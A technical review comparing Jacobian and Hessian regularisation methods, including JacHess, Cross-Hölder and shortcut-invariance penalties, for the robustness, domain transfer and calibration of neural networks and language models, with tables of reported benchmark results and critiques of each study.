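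Zhang and colleagues justify reducing the model's sensitivity to its input with a bound on how much reward a robot can lose to noisy observations. A small error in one movement changes what the robot sees next, which can cause a larger error in the next movement. The bound is proportional to the model's sensitivity, the size of the noise and L^H, where L is the most the environment can magnify an error in one step and H is the number of steps. With L = 1.1 and H = 200, L^H is about 190 million. The bound gives a reason to reduce sensitivity, but it is little help in predicting actual performance unless the environment damps errors.

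The experiments used LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of manipulation tasks. Zhang and colleagues shifted or rotated the camera images, changed their colours, or hid or erased parts of them. Across these five disturbances, RobustVLA succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.8 per cent for RIPT-VLA, a reinforcement-learning method without the robustness penalties. The largest gain was on rotated images, from 79.0 to 82.6 per cent. Under random noise on the robot's movements, average success rose from 50.5 to 54.8 per cent.

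These gains come from more than the gradient penalty. RobustVLA also penalises sudden changes in the model's average actions between updates, and it trains the model under injected noise. With both rotated images and noisy movements, it succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time, barely more than RIPT-VLA's 78.2. A version that adjusted the training noise to the model's success rate reached 82.1 per cent.

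To separate the effects of the two penalties, Zhang and colleagues removed each in turn on one group of tasks, again with rotated images and noisy movements. Performance fell both times, which suggests that the gradient penalty helps. Because the test combined the two disturbances, it does not show how much the penalty helps against altered images alone.

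## Effects on accuracy and on performance in new domains

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Fitting those details often requires logits that change sharply over short distances, so a penalty on J should reduce overfitting and raise accuracy on new text. But a classifier needs some sharp changes. Inserting "not" before "superb" should reverse the classification of a film review, and a model trained to respond weakly to every change in its embeddings may respond too weakly to that one. The penalty should help most when training examples are few, and do the most harm when they are plentiful or the penalty is heavy.

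### Evidence from small image sets

Hoffman and colleagues varied the number of training images per class and kept the penalty weight at 0.01. The table gives the percentage of test images that their networks classified correctly.

| Training images per class | Digits, no penalty | Digits, penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 49.3 | 12.9 | 14.9 |
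| 3 | 67.0 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 20.5 | 23.7 |
| 30 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| All | 98.9 | 99.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty raised accuracy by 2 to 3.4 points with up to 30 images per class and lowered it by 1.4 points with the full 5,000. On digits, the gains were about as large as the uncertainty. With all the digits, the penalty cut ‖J‖_F about thirtyfold without reducing accuracy, so most of the network's sensitivity was evidently unnecessary for classifying them.

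Simpler methods did about as well as input-gradient regularisation on small training sets. With ten digimages per class, weight decay reached 84.3 per cent accuracy, and with ten photographs per class, dropout reached 24.4 per cent. Combining both with input-gradient regularisation raised accuracy to 86.3 and 26.1 per cent, so the benefits of the three methods partly add up.

Varga and colleagues found the same overlap. With 2,000 training digits, the random-projection version of the logit penalty raised accuracy by 0.60 points in a network without dropout and by 0.36 points in one with it. The gain shrank as the training set grew, though some of it remained at 20,000 digits. On the full CIFAR-10 set with data augmentation, every penalty weight from 0.0003 upwards gave lower accuracy than no penalty. A weight of 0.03 did worst, lowering accuracy by 1.2 points in its single run.

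### Accuracy on GLUE

Fine-tuning a language model resembles the small-data case because there are few labelled examples. But these image networks started from random weights, whereas a pretrained model has already learned most of what the task requires, so regularisation may help it less.

In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder compared the logit penalty, applied to training data and to unlabelled text, with L2 regularisation and task-adaptive pretraining. Task-adaptive pretraining continues the model's original word-prediction training on unlabelled text from the task. The table shows average scores over the eight GLUE tasks.

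| Model | No penalty | Logit penalty, training data | Logit penalty, unlabelled text | L2 | Task-adaptive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| OPT-125M | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.722 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.830 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.842 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.875 |

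Averaged over the five models, the penalty lowered the score by 0.003 when applied to training data and raised it by 0.003 when applied to unlabelled text. L2 regularisation, which takes almost no compute, raised the score by 0.004 and beat both versions of the penalty on every model except OPT-6.7B. Someone who has spare unlabelled text and cares only about accuracy would do better to use it for task-adaptive pretraining, which raised the score by 0.015 on average and beat the penalty on all five models.

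The penalty most clearly harmed Llama 2. When it was applied to training data, the model's score fell on all eight tasks, by between 0.006 (MNLI) and 0.028 (QQP). When it was applied to unlabelled text, the score fell on five tasks and rose slightly on three. Llama 2 had the highest scores without a penalty, so it may have had the least overfitting to remove. The penalty may also have been too strong for this model. OPT-6.7B, which is nearly as large and was trained with the same LoRA settings, improved with both versions of the penalty, so neither size nor LoRA by itself explains Llama 2's lower scores.

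Unlabelled text gave a higher score than training data in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and task. The extra text may explain this, but the unlabelled version also works in separate steps, which may change the penalty's effective strength even if λ is the same. A fair test would run the separate steps on the training texts, with their labels hidden.

The penalty's effect varied by task in a way the averages don't show. On SST-2, the film-review task, it lowered the score in all ten comparisons (five models, two versions), while on MNLI, an entailment task, it raised the score in nine of ten. Sentiment often depends on a single word, so lost sensitivity could plausibly hurt a model on SST-2. But some of the differences are tiny. The SST-2 development set has 872 sentences, so a drop of 0.002 amounts to fewer than two sentences per run. The pattern was also picked out after the fact from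 eight tasks, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

RTE has only about 2,500 examples, yet the penalty's average gain there with unlabelled text was 0.004, almost the same as the gain over all tasks. The gain should have been larger on such a small training set if the penalty worked mainly by reducing overfitting. Jukić and Šnajder tested statistical significance only for their own method, so nobody has shown that any of these gains or losses is larger than chance would produce.

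### Training on one source and testing on another

Results look better when the test data come from a different domain than the training data. Jukić and Šnajder paired data sets that have similar tasks but different kinds of text. They trained a model on one data set of each pair and tested it on the other without further training. The penalty used unlabelled text from the training domain only, so training included no text from the new domain.

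| Trained on → tested on | OPT-6.7B, no penalty | OPT-6.7B, penalty | Llama 2, no penalty | Llama 2, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → SST-2 | 0.832 | 0.865 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.832 |
| RTE → QNLI | 0.742 | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| QNLI → RTE | 0.794 | 0.804 | 0.832 | 0.842 |
| MRPC → QQP | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.761 |
| QQP → MRPC | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

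All twelve scores rose by 0.8 to 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. The average gain was 1.7 points for OPT-6.7B and 1.1 for Llama 2. For Llama 2, this reverses the in-distribution result. The penalty lowered its QQP score from 0.910 to 0.890 when it was trained on QQP, but raised the score from 0.741 to 0.761 when it was trained on MRPC.

All twelve comparisons showed gains, which is unlikely to be luck. If the penalty had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of twelve gains would be 1 in 4,096. But the two models share the same data, so the comparisons are not independent. Counting each pair of data sets once raises the chance to 1 in 64, which still overstates the evidence because each data set appears in two pairs.

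It is less clear that the penalty caused the improvement, because the penalised models had 1,000 texts that the unpenalised ones lacked. The comparison also leaves out the version of the penalty that needs no extra text, as well as L2 regularisation and task-adaptive pretraining, which both did better than the penalty in-distribution. Leaving out L2 matters because L2 did better than a Jacobian penalty in a similar test on images. Hoffman and colleagues trained on one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another, USPS, whose smaller images had to be enlarged. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent without regularisation, 81.3 with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3 with L2.

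The scores without the penalty also leave a lot of room for improvement. On IMDb reviews, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 scored 0.789 and 0.824 after training on up to 10,000 SST-2 examples. In the 2020 study described below, BERT, a far smaller model, reached 87.7 per cent on IMDb after ordinary training on all 67,000 SST-2 examples. Much of the apparent domain gap may therefore come from having too few training examples, which other methods could also make up for.

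The QNLI-to-RTE pair hardly tests a harmful shift, because OPT-6.7B scored higher on RTE after training on QNLI (0.794) than after training on RTE itself (0.750). This is probably because the QNLI training set was four times as large.

### BERT with full training sets

In 2020, Cheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on BERT-base. They used the complete training sets, so their results apply to settings where labelled data are plentiful. They penalised the Jacobian of the probabilities and chose the penalty weight from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 by the score on in-distribution development data. They used the same data to measure in-distribution performance.

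The training sets were SST-2, MNLI and two versions of SQuAD. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by marking a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. It outputs the probabilities of each position being the start or the end of the answer, and the start and end probabilities each get their own penalty. Version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, which the model has to recognise.

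Of the tests on other data, BioASQ (questions about biomedical articles) and IMDb (long reviews by amateurs) cover new domains. Adversarial SQuAD and HANS are fixed sets of examples designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. Adversarial SQuAD adds to the passage a distracting sentence that shares many words with the question and contains a plausible wrong answer. In HANS, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another that contains all its words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "The lawyer thanked the judge".

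The table also includes two methods that compare the model's predictions before and after adding random or near-worst-case noise to the embeddings. The question-answering scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other scores are percentages correct.

| Test | Ordinary training | Jacobian penalty | Random noise | Worst-case noise | BERT-large, ordinary training |
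|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 86.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 93.5 |
| BioASQ | 57.1 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| IMDb | 87.7 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddSent | 54.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.6 | 59.3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, AddOneSent | 64.8 | 65.3 | 66.4 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
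| HANS | 58.4 | 62.6 | 59.9 | 67.7 | 67.9 |

The Jacobian penalty did not raise any of the four in-distribution scores, but it raised four of the five out-of-distribution scores. Llama 2, a much larger model trained with a different penalty, showed roughly the same pattern. The MNLI results also fit the evidence on training-set size. BERT gained 0.4 points from the logit penalty on training data when it had 10,000 examples, but nothing from the probability penalty when it had all 393,000. The scores on MNLI and SQuAD 1.1 may also have stayed the same because the model was confident on most of its training examples, which would have made the penalty almost vanish.

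The largest drop, 2.3 points, was on SQuAD 2.0. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the penalty treats all outputs alike, which is a particular problem when some questions have no answer. Changing one name or date can make a question unanswerable, so the model needs the kind of sensitivity that the penalty suppresses. The score without the penalty was 76.5, so even the best of the three weights they tried was apparently too large.

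The largest gain in a new domain came from the same SQuAD 2.0 training. On BioASQ, F1 rose by 3.7 points, and the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 41.7 to 46.0 per cent. This may reflect better transfer, or the penalty may just have made the model less likely to reply that there is no answer. Every question in this version of BioASQ has an answer in the passage, so that change would raise the BioASQ score without any better understanding of biomedical text, and would lower the score on SQuAD 2.0. Counting how often each model replied that there was no answer would show which explanation is right.

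In transfer from SST-2 to IMDb, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, whereas the logit penalty raised it by almost a point for OPT-6.7B and Llama 2. The studies differ in model, training-set size, output penalised and use of unlabelled text, any of which could have contributed to the disagreement.

The 4.2-point gain on HANS is harder to explain by lower sensitivity alone, because the test depends on word order, and a less sensitive model should respond less to word order. Perhaps the penalty weakened the model's reliance on shared words more than its use of grammar. Accuracy was still only 62.6 per cent, on a test where guessing scores 50 per cent. The gains on Adversarial SQuAD were small, and on AddOneSent the share of exactly matching answers fell from 59.0 to 58.4 per cent. None of these tests uses changes chosen to fool the penalised model in particular, so they provide little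 evidence about its resistance to an attacker.

The two noise-based methods mostly did better. The one using random noise beat ordinary training on all nine tests, and the one using worst-case noise beat it on eight. Cheng and colleagues then left the Jacobian penalty out of their experiment with unlabelled text because it had helped little with full labels. With half the SST-2 labels hidden, three versions of the worst-case method scored between 92.1 and 92.4 per cent, about the same as ordinary training with all the labels. It is not known whether the Jacobian penalty would have gained as much, though the later study found it most useful with unlabelled text.

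### The price of robustness

A penalty on the whole of J cannot distinguish harmful sensitivity from useful sensitivity. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization*, give the resulting loss a formal definition. Suppose the spectral norm of J may not exceed γ at any input. The price of robustness is then

price(γ) = lowest task loss within the limit − lowest task loss without it

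A limit on a model's sensitivity increases its loss only if the limit is below the sensitivity the task needs. For example, if the correct output is 3x, where x has variance 1, and the loss is the squared error, the best linear model with a slope of at most 2 is 2x, which has an expected loss of (3 − 2)² = 1. If the limit is 3 or more, the model can fit the output exactly, so the limit adds no loss. This is consistent with the result for the digit network that lost almost all its sensitivity but none of its accuracy.

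A limit on input gradients cannot improve the best possible model, so the loss in accuracy, defined by comparing the best possible models with and without the limit, is never negative. Penalties still sometimes raise measured accuracy, because they can make it easier to find a good model from limited data. The defined loss therefore measures the harm from a penalty but leaves out this benefit.

Mumcu and Yilmaz propose to lower the price by limiting J only in the directions that an attack would use. Their setting is AI agents that share an environment, and the disturbance is a shock to that environment, such as a sudden rise in demand, not a change to a text prompt. The method starts at the current input and takes K steps that each increase the loss. If u_t is the normalised direction of step t and J_t the Jacobian at that point, the penalty is

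(1/K) Σ_t ‖J_t u_t‖²

Any model that obeys the limit in all directions also obeys it in the attack directions. The directional limit therefore allows at least as many models, and the loss of accuracy is equal or smaller. The paper, which has no experiments, also proves that the directional limit allows strictly more models if the attack directions all lie within some smaller subspace of the inputs. The loss of accuracy may still be the same, since the extra models may all be worse at the task.

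The proof that more models qualify constructs a model that responds strongly in directions outside the subspace, and assumes that attacks on it still stay inside. This assumption is weak because an attack follows the gradient of the loss, which depends on the model's Jacobian. If the responses outside the subspace affect the loss, the attack will also move outside it. The construction works only when those responses change outputs that don't affect the loss, at least to first order.

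The directional penalty can leave little unpenalised, as the toy matrix J = [[3, 0], [−1, 2]] shows. At p = (0.5, 0.5), with class 1 correct, the attack's first step points along u = (−0.89, 0.45), and ‖Ju‖² is 10.4, compared with a full penalty of 14. The remaining 3.6 comes from the perpendicular direction, (0.45, 0.89), which raises both logits by 1.34 and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Centring the logits reduces the full penalty to 10 without any attack. For every two-class classifier, the directional penalty at the starting point is at least as large as the centred one. With many classes or actions, the directional penalty could leave more unpenalised.

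The input directions that attacks exploit are often the ones a model needs for its task. If a sentiment classifier relies on the word "superb", changing that word is also a good way to fool it. Limiting the model's response in those directions would then also limit the response it needs to classify accurately.

Memory and computation are obstacles too, since the method needs several attack steps for each training example. Mumcu and Yilmaz also suspect that LoRA's small matrices are too restrictive to make a model less sensitive in some directions while keeping it sensitive in others. If so, the method would suit full fine-tuning better than the less resource-intensive methods, such as LoRA, that developers often use for large models.

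### Penalising shortcut features

Another way to choose directions is to identify shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but may not in a new domain. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) try to reduce an image classifier's reliance on shortcuts without being told what they are.

Their method compresses each image into a short vector whose coordinates should each capture a separate property, such as colour or shape. It measures the correlation v_i between each coordinate and the label. During training it adds noise to the coordinates in proportion to v_i and an overall strength α, and it penalises the resulting change in the logits. For small noise, this last penalty is approximately

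α² Σ_i v_i² ‖J_i‖²

where J_i is the column of J for coordinate i. In the toy matrix, the two columns have squared lengths 10 and 4. If their correlations with the label are 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted terms are 0.1 and 3.24, so almost the whole penalty falls on the second coordinate.

The main test was to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that used only shape could score at most about 75 per cent. Colour matched the label at varying rates in the training images, and this relation was reversed in the out-of-distribution test.

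| Training images whose colour matched the label | Ordinary, in-distribution | Ordinary, out-of-distribution | Targeted noise, in-distribution | Targeted noise, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| 90% | 83.2 | 27.3 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.0 | 70.8 | 70.3 |

When colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time, targeted noise lowered in-distribution accuracy by 11 points and raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 44. The loss was unavoidable, since no model that ignores colour can exceed 75 per cent. Shortcuts can raise in-distribution accuracy, so a fall in it does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse at the intended task. However, the method also lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no shortcut to remove.

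Noise of equal strength in every coordinate did not improve out-of-distribution accuracy. This suggests that the ordinary logit penalty, which also treats all coordinates alike, would not help either, at least where the problem is one strong shortcut. The gains across the language data sets may have another cause, or those data sets may contain weaker shortcuts.

The results with features from a pretrained image network were closer to practical use. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds when most training photographs showed each kind in its usual habitat. Average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.1 per cent, while accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 72.6 to 87.3 per cent. On tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 81.6 to 83.3 per cent, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

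The method would be difficult to apply to word embeddings. It needs each coordinate to represent one property, and Pal and colleagues found that it stopped working when properties were mixed. An embedding coordinate in BERT has no such separate meaning. The method also assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than genuine evidence does. In film reviews, "superb" strongly predicts a favourable verdict because it expresses one, and a penalty based on correlation would suppress it along with any real shortcut.

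### Penalising marked tokens

People can often tell these cases apart. They would mark an actor's name as irrelevant to whether a review is favourable and leave "superb" unmarked. An established method called "right for the right reasons" uses such marks. Each input feature gets a value m_i between 0 (relevant) and 1 (irrelevant), and the training loss includes

λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so features marked 0 add nothing to the penalty. If only the second input were marked irrelevant, the penalty for the toy logit Jacobian would be 4 instead of 14, and it would not limit the model's sensitivity to the first input.

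Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, point out that a small gradient at the training example can become large after a tiny change to the irrelevant features. They therefore penalise the largest such gradient within a distance ε:

λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, for ‖ξ‖ < ε

If this maximum is δ, changing the features marked 1 by a length of at most ε moves the output by at most δε. Finding the true maximum is intractable, so the paper offers three substitutes: the largest value among several random points, the largest value found by a gradient-based search, and a computed upper bound. The paper applies the approach to models as large as BERT.

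For text, the advantage over an ordinary logit penalty is that ε can be large. Replacing one actor's name with another should not change the model's output, so the region around a name can extend to other names in the embedding space without conflicting with the task. An unselective penalty does not allow this, because a region that large around "superb" might also contain "terrible".

The drawback is that annotators must mark irrelevant tokens in the training examples, although Ghitu and colleagues report that marking a fifth of the examples can be enough, and that the quality of the marks matters more than their number. Some shortcuts cannot be marked. In HANS, the misleading cue is that two sentences share their words, but every one of those words is also needed to work out who did what to whom, so an annotator could not mark any of them as irrelevant.

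## Penalising hidden layers and curvature

The logit penalty lowers the slope of the logits at each training text, but a small change to the input can still flip the answer if the slope rises quickly nearby. Cross-Hölder regularisation therefore also penalises the curvature of the logits. In *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jukić and Šnajder propose JacHess, which penalises slope and curvature at the output of every transformer layer. JacHess raised scores on language tasks much more than the logit penalty did.

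### Adding the curvature of the logits

The Hessian H of a logit holds its second derivatives, with one row and one column per input coordinate. Its spectral norm is the largest curvature, upwards or downwards, in any direction. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, used this norm to bound the distance to a changed answer. Let f be the gap between the highest logit and another one, and suppose that the spectral norm of f's Hessian is at most κ everywhere within distance R of the input. Closing the gap then takes a change of length at least

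min(R, f / (‖∇f‖ + Rκ/2))

At the best R the two terms are equal, which gives the same distance as the earlier quadratic equation. For a gap of 1.2, a slope of 4.47 and κ = 10, that distance is 0.22, whereas choosing R = 0.5 guarantees only 0.17. Finding a network's worst curvature over a whole region takes too much computation during training, so the penalty uses the curvature at the training examples. This substitute is good only if the network is nearly quadratic around each example, unlike the function with zero slope and curvature at every integer.

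For an example whose correct class is c, Cross-Hölder regularisation adds

λ₁ Σ_j (‖∇f_j‖ + λ₂‖H_j‖₂)

Here f_j = z_c − z_j, H_j is the Hessian of f_j, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. Adding the same function to every logit does not change this penalty. To estimate the spectral norm of H_j, Mustafa and colleagues start from a random direction v and take ten gradient steps that increase ‖H_j v‖. Software can compute H_j v without building H_j by differentiating the dot product of v and the gradient of f_j.

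The tests of Cross-Hölder used small image networks with smooth Swish units. In a network made only of linear layers and ReLUs, the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the penalty would miss the sharp bends. On handwritten digits, Cross-Hölder matched the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which has no curvature term, up to an attack radius of 4.0 and did better beyond it. On photographs of clothing, it again beat the cross-Lipschitz penalty, but adversarial training did better than both up to a radius of 4.0.

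A curvature penalty also behaves differently from a gradient penalty when it is too heavy. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) compared the two on a problem with two input coordinates. When the gradient penalty far outweighed the task loss, the network learned to make its gradient zero in certain regions, usually near the edge of the training data. The Hessian penalty gave more sensible results. This is probably because an extreme Hessian penalty favours a linear function, which can still classify inputs, whereas an extreme gradient penalty favours a constant one.

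### Estimating the Hessian

Jukić and Šnajder use the Frobenius norm of the Hessian because they can estimate it by random projection. For one output z_j, they compute the gradient with respect to the embeddings, take its dot product with a random vector v, and differentiate again. This gives H_j v, whose squared length equals ‖H_j‖²_F on average over v.

For example, z = x₁² + x₁x₂ has the gradient (2x₁ + x₂, x₁) and the Hessian [[2, 1], [1, 0]], whose squared entries sum to 6. With v = (1, 1), the dot product of v and the gradient is 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (3, 1), with squared length 10. With v = (1, −1), the dot product is x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (1, 1), with squared length 2. The two estimates average 6, which matches the exact sum. Training on this penalty requires a third differentiation, with respect to the weights.

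The Frobenius norm is a much looser guide to the worst case for H than for J. For a two-class logit Jacobian, it exceeds the spectral norm by at most 41 per cent, but the Hessian for a twenty-token review in BERT-base has 15,360 rows, so its Frobenius norm can be up to 124 times its spectral norm. The penalty may therefore mainly reduce many mild curvatures instead of the one that an attacker would use.

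Anyone reproducing the method should also check how the code scales v. The 2024 preprint of *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* describes v as a unit vector but gives no correcting factor. Without one, this Hessian norm would be 124 times too small. The journal version uses standard normal vectors, which need no correction.

### The JacHess penalty

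For a model with K transformer layers, the JacHess penalty is

Σ_k ( λ_k‖J^(k)‖_F + λ_k Σ_{d∈D(k)} ‖H_d^(k)‖_F )

J^(k) contains the derivatives of layer k's output with respect to the input embeddings, not the output of the layer below. H_d^(k) is the Hessian of coordinate d of that output. A layer of BERT-base has 768 output coordinates per token, so the method draws a small random set D(k) of them for each batch, ten by default. It sums the norms over all tokens in the text.

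The weights λ_k depend on the pretrained model. Before fine-tuning, Jukić and Šnajder measure the Jacobian norm of each layer and collect these norms in a vector j. The preprint then sets

λ = ξ softmax(−j)

where ξ equals the learning rate. Layers that are already smooth get the largest weights. The aim is to preserve the pretrained model's pattern of smoothness, and with it the knowledge from pretraining. For three layers with norms 1, 2 and 3, the shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. With norms of 10, 20 and 30, the first layer would get more than 99.99 per cent, so the formula can amount to penalising a single layer. The paper does not list the norms, which leaves open how evenly the penalty was spread.

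The weights are also small. They add up to ξ, which is 0.00002 for BERT, so a weighted average norm of 500 would add only 0.01 to the loss. Their small size matters when the penalty shares a step with the task loss, but less in separate steps on unlabelled text, especially if those steps have their own Adam optimiser, which rescales small gradients. This may help explain why JacHess worked better on unlabelled text.

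The JacHess penalty does not cover the linear map that turns the last layer's output into logits, so training could lower the penalty without changing the logits. For example, halving that output and doubling the map's weights would halve the last layer's penalty. Measuring the logit Jacobian before and after training would show whether this happens.

### Scores on GLUE and in new domains

The table compares average GLUE scores. Except in the column for training data, each penalty acts on 1,000 unlabelled texts.

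| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Logit penalty | Cross-Hölder | JacHess, training data | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| OPT-125M | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.837 | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.876 | 0.895 |

JacHess scored 2.0 to 4.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 1.6 to 3.5 points higher than the logit penalty. Cross-Hölder scored only 0.6 points higher on average than the logit penalty, and on Llama 2 it scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. JacHess also raised all five models' scores on SST-2, the film-review task where the logit penalty had lowered them.

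The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning favours JacHess, because only JacHess used extra unlabelled text. Task-adaptive pretraining, which also uses unlabelled text, came within 1.4 points of JacHess on average. With only the training data, JacHess beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and its average gain was about the same as that of task-adaptive pretraining.

Jukić and Šnajder mark 35 of the 40 differences between JacHess and ordinary fine-tuning as statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If each test compared five runs with five, its p-value could not be below 2/252, or about 0.008. No result could then remain significant if their correction covered more than six comparisons, so they cannot have corrected for all eight tasks at once. The consistency of the gains across models is better evidence than the individual tests.

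JacHess improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons on new domains. The average gain was 3.6 points for OPT-6.7B and 3.4 for Llama 2, compared with 1.7 and 1.1 for the logit penalty. The largest gain was on MRPC after Llama 2 had trained on QQP, another paraphrase task. Llama 2 scored 0.790 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.799 with the logit penalty and 0.861 with JacHess. Cross-Hölder did better than JacHess only in transfer from SST-2 to IMDb, on both models.

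### Corrupted tokens

JacHess had the highest score on every model when 20 per cent of tokens were replaced by the "unknown" marker. On Llama 2, it scored 0.829, compared with 0.804 for the logit penalty. But it also had the highest score on clean text, so the next table shows how far each score fell.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Logit penalty | Cross-Hölder | JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
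| BERT | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| OPT-125M | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.083 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.082 | 0.059 | 0.070 | 0.066 |

JacHess made the three smaller models clearly more robust. Corrupting the text lowered OPT-6.7B's score as much with JacHess as without any penalty, and both large models' scores fell least with the logit penalty. On these models, JacHess therefore beats the logit penalty on corrupted text only because its clean scores are higher.

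### Which part of JacHess produces the gain

Jukić and Šnajder also tested JacHess with parts removed or changed. The "Jacobian only" version penalises every layer but has no Hessian term.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Logits only | Jacobian only | Equal layer weights | Full JacHess | Opposite layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.783 | 0.733 |
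| OPT-125M | 0.694 | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.739 | 0.692 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.826 | 0.832 | 0.821 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.803 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.868 | 0.870 | 0.811 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.819 |

The full method gained an average of 3.0 points over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.5 when the penalty was restricted to the logits and 0.4 without the Hessian term. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from penalising curvature in the hidden layers. The evidence would be firmer if the "logits only" version were clearly defined. The main text describes it as JacHess applied to the logits, but the table's caption mentions only the logits' Hessian norms.

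One possible explanation is that hidden layers must stay sensitive to the words to pass on information about them. A Jacobian penalty discourages that sensitivity, whereas a curvature penalty need not, because a linear map can keep all the information and have no curvature. The study does not test this explanation.

The choice of layer weights matters mainly because a poor choice can do harm. Equal weights gave about three-quarters of the full gain, but giving the largest weights to the least smooth layers made all five models perform worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama 2 lost almost five points. Those layers may compute something that requires high sensitivity.

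Llama 2 also did best with ten to twenty sampled coordinates. It scored 0.873 with none, 0.886 with five, 0.895 with ten, 0.892 with twenty and 0.880 with fifty. Jukić and Šnajder attribute the drop at fifty to excessive smoothing. The formula adds up the sampled Hessian norms without dividing by their number, so the Hessian term is about five times as large with fifty coordinates as with ten. The experiment therefore changed both the strength of the penalty and the quality of the sample. Dividing by the number of coordinates would separate the two effects.

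Choosing the best settings on the development sets slightly inflates the headline gain, but the best few settings differ by at most about a point.

### Training time

JacHess multiplies Llama 2's training time by 3.2 when the unlabelled set is as large as the training set, and by an estimated 1.22 when it is a tenth of that size. Most of the improvement in scores came from the first 1,000 unlabelled texts, though adding more kept reducing the variation between runs. In his thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić accepts that even the 1.22-fold increase may be impractical at large scale.

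The measured training time is surprisingly short. A factor of 3.2 means that a pass over the unlabelled text takes only 2.2 times as long as ordinary training on the same number of examples. But Llama 2 has 32 layers, so ten coordinates per layer give 320 Hessian norms, and estimating each one separately would take the equivalent of well over a hundred full backward passes. The released code presumably combines many of these estimates, and it would be sensible to time JacHess before using it on a large model.

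### Calibration

Jukić and Šnajder measured calibration in two ways on the six GLUE tasks with two classes. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what actually happened. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, eight in this case, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

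Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. If half of all predictions fall in a bin with 90 per cent confidence and 80 per cent accuracy, that bin adds 0.05. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model | Brier: ordinary | Brier: Cross-Hölder | Brier: JacHess | ECE: ordinary | ECE: Cross-Hölder | ECE: JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
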